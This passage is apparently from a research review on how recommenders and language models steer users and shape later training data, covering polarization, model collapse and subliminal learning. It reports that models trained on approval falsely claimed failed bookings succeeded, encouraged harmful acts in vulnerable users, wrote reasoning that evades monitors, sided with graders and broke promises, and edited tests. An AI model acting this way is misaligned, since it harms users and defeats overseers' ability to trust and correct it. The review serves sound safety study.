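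The fix failed in a toy news recommender, where a small network predicted which type of article each user would click. Users became more interested in whatever type of article the network put at the top, and they used the service more or less often depending on how much they liked it. Over 20 paired runs, population-based training made the network accurate sooner than ordinary training did. It also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Among networks with the same accuracy, those from population-based training had changed users more than those from ordinary training if the accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below. Only fairly accurate networks seem to have benefited from changing their users. Ordinary training also changed users, because every recommendation in the simulation does.

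### Recommenders that plan ahead

Reinforcement learning can directly reward a recommender for influencing users, since it trains the recommender on the clicks it collects over a whole sequence of recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace a causal path from a recommendation through the user's opinions to later clicks. They say that a recommender exploits this path if, in some situation, it recommends something that the same training would not have taught it to recommend if recommendations didn't change opinions. This definition distinguishes steering users' opinions from changing them incidentally by showing people what they already like.

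Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It has data on how often the user has clicked on each source, but not on the user's opinions. The five users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. When a partisan user gets an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers took this effect, in simplified form, from studies of polarization on social media.

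With a left-wing user, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the sequence testing the user's reaction to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists don't become polarized in this simulation, and the recommender showed them what they liked.

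The strategy increases total clicks because it loses some early but has a lasting benefit. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. If seven right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75%, the system would lose 2.1 expected clicks on those seven and gain 5.25 over the last 15 recommendations.

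Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy. Their result therefore shows that polarizing users is the best policy in this simulation, but not how easily a commercial system would discover such a policy. They also built a crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then kept to the most successful one. It earned similar rewards, which they take as a sign that a recommender can do well without exploiting users. But about a third of its random choices would have shown a partisan user the opposing side, so it also benefited from some polarization.

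### Measuring an undesired shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for companies to predict how a recommender will change its users before deploying it. The method trains a model of users on past recommendations and choices, then uses it to simulate how their preferences would change under a new recommender.

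To judge whether a change in a user's preferences is undesired, they compare the new preferences with two baselines they consider safe. The first is the preferences the user had at the start. The second is the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. A shift is suspect if the items the user chose are worth much more by the user's new preferences than by either baseline.

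They tested the idea on simulated users who choose more predictably when they have certain tastes, so a recommender could gain by moving them towards those tastes. One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. They also trained a version of each that counted the two comparison values as part of its reward. The table gives the average total value of the chosen items, measured by each set of preferences.

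| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with safeguard | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with safeguard | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. Adding the safeguard to the long-run recommender kept users much closer to both comparisons but reduced its engagement by 30%, which a company might not accept. The safeguarded recommender's high values in the last two columns are unsurprising because training rewarded exactly those values.

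In practice, a company would have to rely on its model of users, and the experiment suggests that such a model may be too optimistic. Measured by users' initial preferences, the model estimated the value of the long-run recommender without the safeguard at 1.28, when the true value was −0.08. Measured by users' preferences under random recommendations, the estimate was 2.05 and the true value was −1.09. The model still correctly ranked this recommender below the one with the safeguard.

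Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would manipulate users, and that not every real setting would reward manipulation. The results show that their measures can detect a large shift once it occurs, but not how common such shifts are.

### No neutral baseline

Both comparisons are open to objection. Judging a recommender by what a user liked at the start penalizes it for introducing them to jazz, even if they are glad it did. Random recommendations aren't neutral either, since people's tastes also change when they see a random selection of videos.

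Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that the problem is more basic than the choice of comparison. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one loses the system 100 points by his present preferences, but it makes him a believer, and each one he sees after that earns 100 points. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment therefore gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would have objected to being converted, but once converted he would object to being changed back.

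They compare eight ways of choosing which preferences should count and find a flaw in each.

| What the system should satisfy | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Their final preferences | Justifies any change that the person ends up approving of |
| Their initial preferences | Holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people develop further, and can still reward unwanted influence |
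| Their preferences at each moment, with no influence on those preferences allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Their preferences at each moment, with no planning ahead | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires a value judgement, and can still push people away from those preferences |
| Every set of preferences the person could come to have, none of which may judge the result worse than inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

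A system that serves a fixed set of preferences may still have a reason to change them, as a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to write, which changes those preferences, and will then keep him writing even though he is miserable.

The mathematics alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe someone who dislikes exercise until they take it up, and many people would want an assistant to encourage that. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either build systems that rarely do anything or make contestable judgements about which influence is legitimate. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of legitimate influence.

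This objection applies to calling a shift undesired, but it has less force against the claim that a system steers users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of steering depends only on whether the system would have acted differently if it couldn't change the user. An experimenter can test this in a simulation without deciding whether the change was good.

### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a recommender that chooses from a fixed list. Companies have an incentive to train chatbots on user ratings, which cost much less than ratings from paid annotators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this training with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe.

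Other language models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The researchers then generated new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings they tried:

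- When users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent, it learned to encourage them.
- A booking assistant faced a tool that always failed. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. In this simulation users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.
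- A chatbot that answered political questions learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme their views.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment so that only a minority did. The model saw a short background note on each user, which described those in the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and everyone else as independent. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the notes did not say that these users were gullible.

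Such targeting earns the most approval because most users like sensible advice and the rest like harmful encouragement. It is also hard to detect. The model trained with a 2% minority scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

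When the researchers let the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would therefore miss most of these cases. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour after training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them, and the model trained on the winner. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

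Most of the harms that El and Zou measured became more common, but the absolute changes were small. In the variant, false claims in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The harm became rarer in one of the ten combinations of model and harm. False claims in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although the posts won more often.

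These results are weaker evidence of steering than those of Williams and colleagues. Under the simpler method, misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, while its success against the original model rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If dishonesty were winning over the audience, success should have risen more. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might make it less accurate regardless of what the audience prefers. Training another copy on randomly chosen versions of the pitches would test this.

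### What simulated users leave out

Because the researchers chose how the simulated users would react, a trained system may be exploiting a quirk that real people don't share. El and Zou partly checked for this by showing people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained model. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience.

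The simulation therefore predicted people's preferences well in this case. The test doesn't show that deception persuaded them, because misleading claims became only 0.3 percentage points more common, far too small a change to explain most of the improvement. The test also measured only which product people said they would be more likely to buy.

Williams and colleagues didn't use real users, partly because it would be unethical to encourage real people to take drugs. They argue that realism matters less if a small vulnerable minority is enough to produce harmful behaviour. This is a good answer to the objection that most people wouldn't reward harmful replies. But the model also has to identify the vulnerable users, and a real conversation may contain weaker clues than a background note written for the experiment.

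Studies with real people show that language models can influence decisions when given a goal that calls for it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a study in which Sabour and colleagues gave advisers based on GPT-4o a hidden objective, and the odds that people chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold. People still rated the advisers as helpful, so approval ratings would not have revealed the problem. The paper also cites a study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and colleagues, in which how often a model tried to manipulate people didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded, so counting manipulative replies in a simulation is a poor guide to the harm they would do.

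Newer models may also resist pressure that changed older ones. In *CogManip* (2026), researchers instructed models to steer users towards an option, prolong the conversation or make users more dependent. The instructions barely changed how manipulative GPT-5.4 was. But a model that resists instructions may not resist training. The model that Williams and colleagues started with also behaved well in most settings until training rewarded it for behaving badly.

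### How well the training signal predicts steering

The theorems suggest that systems trained on long-run outcomes should influence what they predict, while those that only fit past data should not. The recommender experiments mostly support this, since recommenders that planned ahead changed their users more than short-sighted ones did. In the guessing test, systems trained by gradient descent did not use the trick until an outer loop rewarded it.

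Williams and colleagues' chatbots seem to break the rule, because each round of training used only past conversations, most of them one or two exchanges long. But a forecaster trained on past data can't change the recorded outcomes it has to match, whereas a chatbot trained on past conversations learns to repeat replies that won approval, which the replies partly caused. This kind of training therefore rewards influence on the user even when all the data are old.

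A short time horizon therefore gives limited protection. Carroll and colleagues point out that it rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but also hides delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system with a short horizon favours clickbait that one with a longer horizon might avoid. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of cases where a change in the person is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if it raises average satisfaction in the long run.

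Longer horizons also make training harder. When Williams and colleagues extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

### Models that side with their grader

Rewarding a model for getting approval can also teach it to care about whatever gives the approval. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that works only to please its grader behaves the same as one that does good work for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes its grader wants. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the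 extent that such beliefs change its behaviour.

Researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another, and the other copy learns the reverse. If both copies write code in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is favoring the grader over users. The documents describe both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users wanted the same thing.

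To check the test, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some of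 the longer ones.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
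|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had been tested only under a grader that rewarded honesty, it would have looked more honest than the early one. A similar pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short tasks, the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

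The main trend comes from one training run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. If the method finds no reward-seeking in another model, that might only mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

This experiment is relevant to the worry that AI systems will shape their own training, because a system can do that deliberately only if it considers what training rewards. Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Both kinds would side with the grader in these tests, but they might behave differently once the grader could no longer affect them.

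## Experiments on models trained on their own output or on text about AI

AI systems already affect the data used to train later models, mostly by accident. The text that developers collect from the web includes model output. It also includes what people write about AI systems, from which models learn what behavior to expect from an AI. Developers also use existing models to write or select training data for new ones.

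All of this can happen without the model having a goal. Even when a model writes data for a successor, it can pass on traits that nobody meant to include. To influence later models deliberately, a model would need a goal about what they should be like. It could then pursue that goal in any of these ways, for instance by publishing text for developers to collect.

### Model collapse

Suppose a learner draws 100 numbers from a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a variance of 1. It fits a new Gaussian to them, using their mean and their average squared distance from it. It then discards the numbers, draws 100 new ones from the fitted curve and repeats. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true mean, so each fit underestimates the variance by 1% on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

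If half the numbers in each round come from the original Gaussian instead, the variance stops shrinking almost at once. When the current variance is v times the original, the next one is on average 0.99(0.5 + 0.5v) times the original, ignoring drift in the mean. The variance therefore settles at about 98% of its original value.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues use the term model collapse for the degradation of models trained on their own output, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In early collapse, a model loses rare outcomes. An outcome with a 1% chance has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, and if it doesn't appear, a model that copies the sample's frequencies can never produce it again. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

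A Gaussian provably collapses even if the learner corrects the 1% bias in its variance estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays at 1, but only because a few runs reach very large variances. The variance of any given run goes to zero with probability one. Besides this sampling error, real models can add errors because they are too simple to represent the data or because training finds an imperfect fit.

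In the experiment, the first version of OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, and each later version trained on text generated by the previous one. Perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28 when later versions trained only on generated text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity rose only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original data.

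### Keeping the old data

Developers rarely throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. They therefore compared two approaches, replacing the data in each round and adding new model output to everything collected so far.

For linear regression, earlier work had shown that with replacement, the error after n rounds is n times the first-round error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that with accumulation it is only

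1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first-round error. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. After 100 rounds, replacement multiplies the first-round error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63.

The Gaussian example behaves the same way. If the learner keeps every number, round i reduces the expected variance by 1/i² percent, so it never falls below about 98.4% of its original value. No real data arrives after the first round, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero, but the early fits stay close to the truth and keep the later fits close too.

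Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Every model got worse over successive rounds when generated text replaced the earlier data, while adding the generated text to the earlier data left the loss the same or lower. Later models in the accumulating runs had more data, so the researchers tried replacing the data with equally large sets of purely generated text. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

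Accumulation was less successful with a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and it seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count this as avoiding collapse because the error grew far more slowly than with replacement, but Shumailov and colleagues define the loss of rarer details as the start of collapse.

### The same condition as for retraining

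Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied models that train in each round on a fixed set of real data plus output from the latest model. Let λ be the amount of generated data divided by the amount of real data. Their theorem guarantees that a model starting close enough to the best fit to the real data will return to it if

λ(1 + Ld/α) < 1/2

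Here d is the earth mover's distance between the real data and the best available model's output, α is the curvature of the loss at that model, and L bounds how fast the curvature changes as a data point moves. Even if the best model is perfect, so that d is zero, λ must be below one half, which means generated data must make up less than a third of the mix. The theorem assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, Bertrand and colleagues show under a further assumption that the model stays near the best fit.

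The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In tests on small photographs, one image model stayed stable with equal amounts of real and generated data, a mix the theorem doesn't cover. On a dataset of faces, the same type of model was stable only when λ was below one half. Every model that trained only on its own output got steadily worse.

Bertrand and colleagues compare their result with performative prediction, and the two match exactly in a simple case. Suppose a learner estimates a mean by minimizing squared loss, and a share s of its data comes from its current model while the rest is real. If the model's mean moves by one unit, that share of the data moves by one unit too, so the sensitivity is s. With squared loss, the convergence theorem for performative prediction requires a sensitivity below one. Any fixed share of real data therefore guarantees convergence to the true mean,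 at least with unlimited samples.

If all the data come from the model, the sensitivity is exactly one and the condition fails. Every possible mean then reproduces itself, so retraining does not correct sampling errors, which accumulate and make the mean wander.

A Gaussian whose variance has shrunk to zero generates only a single point, so refitting leaves it unchanged, which makes it performatively stable. It is also performatively optimal if the developer measures loss only on the model's own output, because that output is now perfectly predictable. The developer would have to compare the model with real data to see the collapse as a failure.

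### Small biases that grow

A model can also distort its training data without its developer noticing any loss of quality. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a program that tags photographs. Some users post its tags online, and the developer later collects them as training data. In practice, Google researchers began watermarking machine translations partly to keep their translation model from training on its own output.

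In their example, the photographs show female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A program that always picks the likelier tag labels everyone a nurse. If it supplies half of the new tags, five sixths of them will be "nurse" instead of two thirds. A program that picks tags at random in the original proportions leaves the data unchanged, but it is right only five ninths of the time, compared with two thirds for the one that always picks "nurse". A developer who chooses the more accurate program will therefore distort later data.

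Suppose that in each round people supply m new examples and the model supplies k, and that training adds at most δ to whatever bias is already in the data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias never differs from the bias in the human data by more than

δ(m + k)/m

If the model supplies a share s of the new examples, each round passes on at most a share s of the earlier bias and adds a new error of at most δ. The limit on the bias is therefore δ + sδ + s²δ + …, which equals δ/(1 − s). This is 2δ if the model supplies half the new examples and 10δ if it supplies 90%. Effects accumulated in a similar way in Brown and colleagues' populations with memory.

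The experimental results were consistent with this account. Gender bias grew considerably in a system that labelled who was doing what in a picture. Toxicity and repetition grew in language models, but less when the model sampled its words at random than when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Shumailov and colleagues generated their training text with beam search, so some of the decline they measured may be due to that choice.

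### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now largely agree about the extreme cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that the result depends on how good the first model is and how the amount of data grows. It also cites Barzilai and Shamir (2025), which shows that accumulating data avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

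No single share of real data is safe for every model. Keeping 10% real data was nearly enough for OPT-125m, but in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors built up round after round when 10% of the data was real and fresh.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing much worse than the model would have with the same amount of real data. By this standard, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression model, which accumulates data across rounds, collapses too. After 100 rounds its error is 1.63 times the first-round error, whereas 100 times as much real data would have cut the error to roughly a hundredth of its first-round level. Accumulation keeps generated data from ruining the model, but doesn't make that data a substitute for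 new real data.

Developers can add information by checking what a model generates. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which models help write new practice questions and a strong, verified labeller supplies the answers. Each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the checked data so far. The simple theorems don't cover this case, because the labeller corrects errors that plain retraining would pass on.

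### Learning how an AI behaves from text about AI

Text about AI includes science fiction, news reports and research on how AI systems might deceive people. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that models trained on such text become more likely to behave as the text describes.

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a narrow version of this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had a language model write two sets of documents, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other saying that Claude never does it. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples for a model to copy. The researchers then trained several models on one set or the other, starting from models that had completed only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary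 text.

The largest model, labeled only XL, hacked its reward in 4.7% of test tasks before training on the documents. Training on those that described Claude as a reward hacker raised the rate to 9.1%, while training on the others lowered it to 3.5%. A version of Anthropic's small model Haiku started at 4.1% and rose to 7.2% with the first kind of document or fell to 2.9% with the second. Another large model showed no increase, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

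They then gave the Haiku models realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This removed nearly all the increase in the most serious behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code. Some smaller effects remained, including a greater tendency to agree with users' politics. In a further experiment, ordinary assistant training hid the effect of the documents, but the effect reappeared when the models trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and acknowledge that the models read an unusually large amount of text on one subject.

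For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. For about two thirds of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. The rest came from textbook material and had no such documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

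| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus 1% about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus 1% about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding text about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on questions without matching documents. Adding text about misaligned AIs raised the rate by six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. The evidence that existing web text makes models worse therefore comes mainly from the filtered model. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't indicate a strong inclination to misbehave.

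Post-training narrowed the differences. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on added aligned text chose it 9% of the time. After post-training, the model trained on more text about misaligned AIs behaved better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. They trained only one model of each kind, and answering a written question is much easier than carrying out a plan.

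In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, a second on the same amount of their misaligned ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason by reinforcement learning, without safety training. On the original questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original experiment. In seven tests based on chat, the first two copies behaved at least as well as the third. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores didn't differ significantly.

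This is the most serious objection to the hypothesis so far, because the tests were closer to real use and the model was more capable. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. The result doesn't rule out an effect from training on such documents earlier or in larger amounts, because these came after pretraining and had less than a tenth as many tokens as those in Tice and colleagues' main runs.

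Documents may affect what a model learns from later training more than how it behaves straight away. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about a specification, which describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Models trained on documents about different specifications then learned different values from identical fine-tuning. The delayed effect in Hu and colleagues' further experiment fits this explanation. OpenAI would have missed such an effect because its models had no safety training for the documents to influence.

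The stage of training at which researchers add documents also affects how much we can conclude from a study. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that adding them after post-training, a common shortcut, damages a model's other beliefs. For example, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before it was trained on the documents and 55% afterwards, although they had nothing to do with him. Its preferences also became less consistent. Hu, Tice and OpenAI's researchers all avoided this problem by adding their documents before post-training.

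All these experiments test only half of a feedback loop, the effect of text on behaviour. In the other half, AI systems misbehave, people write about it, and that text enters later training data. Whether misbehaviour keeps growing depends on the two effects multiplied together. If a rise of one percentage point in the share of models that misbehave led to enough new text to cause a rise of two points in the next generation, the problem would grow. If it caused a rise of only half a point, each further rise would be smaller and the share would level off. None of these studies measured how the amount of text responds to behaviour.

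### Data that one model writes for another

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal. Checking the content of training data can therefore miss a trait that the data pass on.

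*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which depends on teacher and student starting with the same parameters. In a simplified version, suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in parameters into changes in the model's output on the number task. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ. One small training step to reduce this difference moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on numbers never moves the student away from the teacher's parameters and usually moves it closer, which means the student can also pick up some of the teacher's other traits.

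Researchers disagree about how widely this happens. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and learning a small add-on. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on, but only to 10.3% with a very large one. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also nearly disappeared when the student's opening instructions differed from those used in training. With no opening instructions, the preference was 12.9% instead of 50.4%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must share their starting parameters, and that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

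Tang and colleagues found exceptions to each of these limits in small models, mostly of 160 million parameters, that had no chat training. A preference did transfer when they trained all the parameters of one of these models. They also tried many training settings for pairs of models with different histories, and counted how often a student's preference for the chosen animal was stronger than that of every student in a comparison group.

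| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely produce even a third as many such runs between different architectures. So transfer does not require shared starting parameters, but it is usually weak without them. The medians exclude every run that failed to beat the comparison group, so they overstate the typical effect.

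In some models, much of the signal came from how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of models and 5 to 36% in another. This conflicts with the shuffling results, which came from chat models. It is still unknown whether large chat models behave more like Nief and colleagues' models or like these small ones.

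Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from finished text. Developers increasingly use this kind of training after pretraining, so it may matter more in practice.

In all these experiments, researchers gave the teacher its preference, and the teacher had no incentive to pass it on. The experiments show that a preference can pass from teacher to student, but not that any model has passed one on deliberately. One of Tice and colleagues' test questions addresses that possibility by asking whether a model designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. A 6.9-billion-parameter model's answer shows how it expects an AI to behave, but doesn't show that it could instill that loyalty in a successor.

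### Stable models and safe ones

A developer can test any of these routes for performative stability by training a trial successor on data that the current model helped produce. Comparing the two models would reveal a bias that is still growing or a trait that is spreading, but not a bias that has stopped growing, because both models would have it to the same degree.

Research on model collapse avoids this difficulty because the real data provide an outside standard for what the model should produce. Under Bertrand and colleagues' conditions, the stable model is also the one that fits those data best. No dataset provides such a standard for a model's values. Retraining might preserve a model that chooses the misaligned action 9% of the time as readily as one that does so 34% of the time. To prefer one of them, a developer needs a separate account of how the model should behave and a test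 of it that doesn't rely on the model's own output.

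## Measurements on deployed platforms and public services

Researchers decide how people react in a simulation, but on a real platform they have to change something and observe the reaction. Most such experiments have changed the order of search results or social media posts, then recorded what people clicked, how they felt or what they believed.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm can change its users. Let z(u) be the data of user u under the firm's present algorithm, and let z_f(u) be the data the same user would produce if the firm switched to algorithm f. The firm's performative power is

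P = the largest value, over all algorithms f the firm could use, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

An investigator decides whose data to count and how to measure distance. On a video platform, the users could be viewers, with the data being the hours each spends on a certain kind of video. They could also be video makers, with the data being the length and subject of their videos. A platform might have a lot of power over one group and little over the other.

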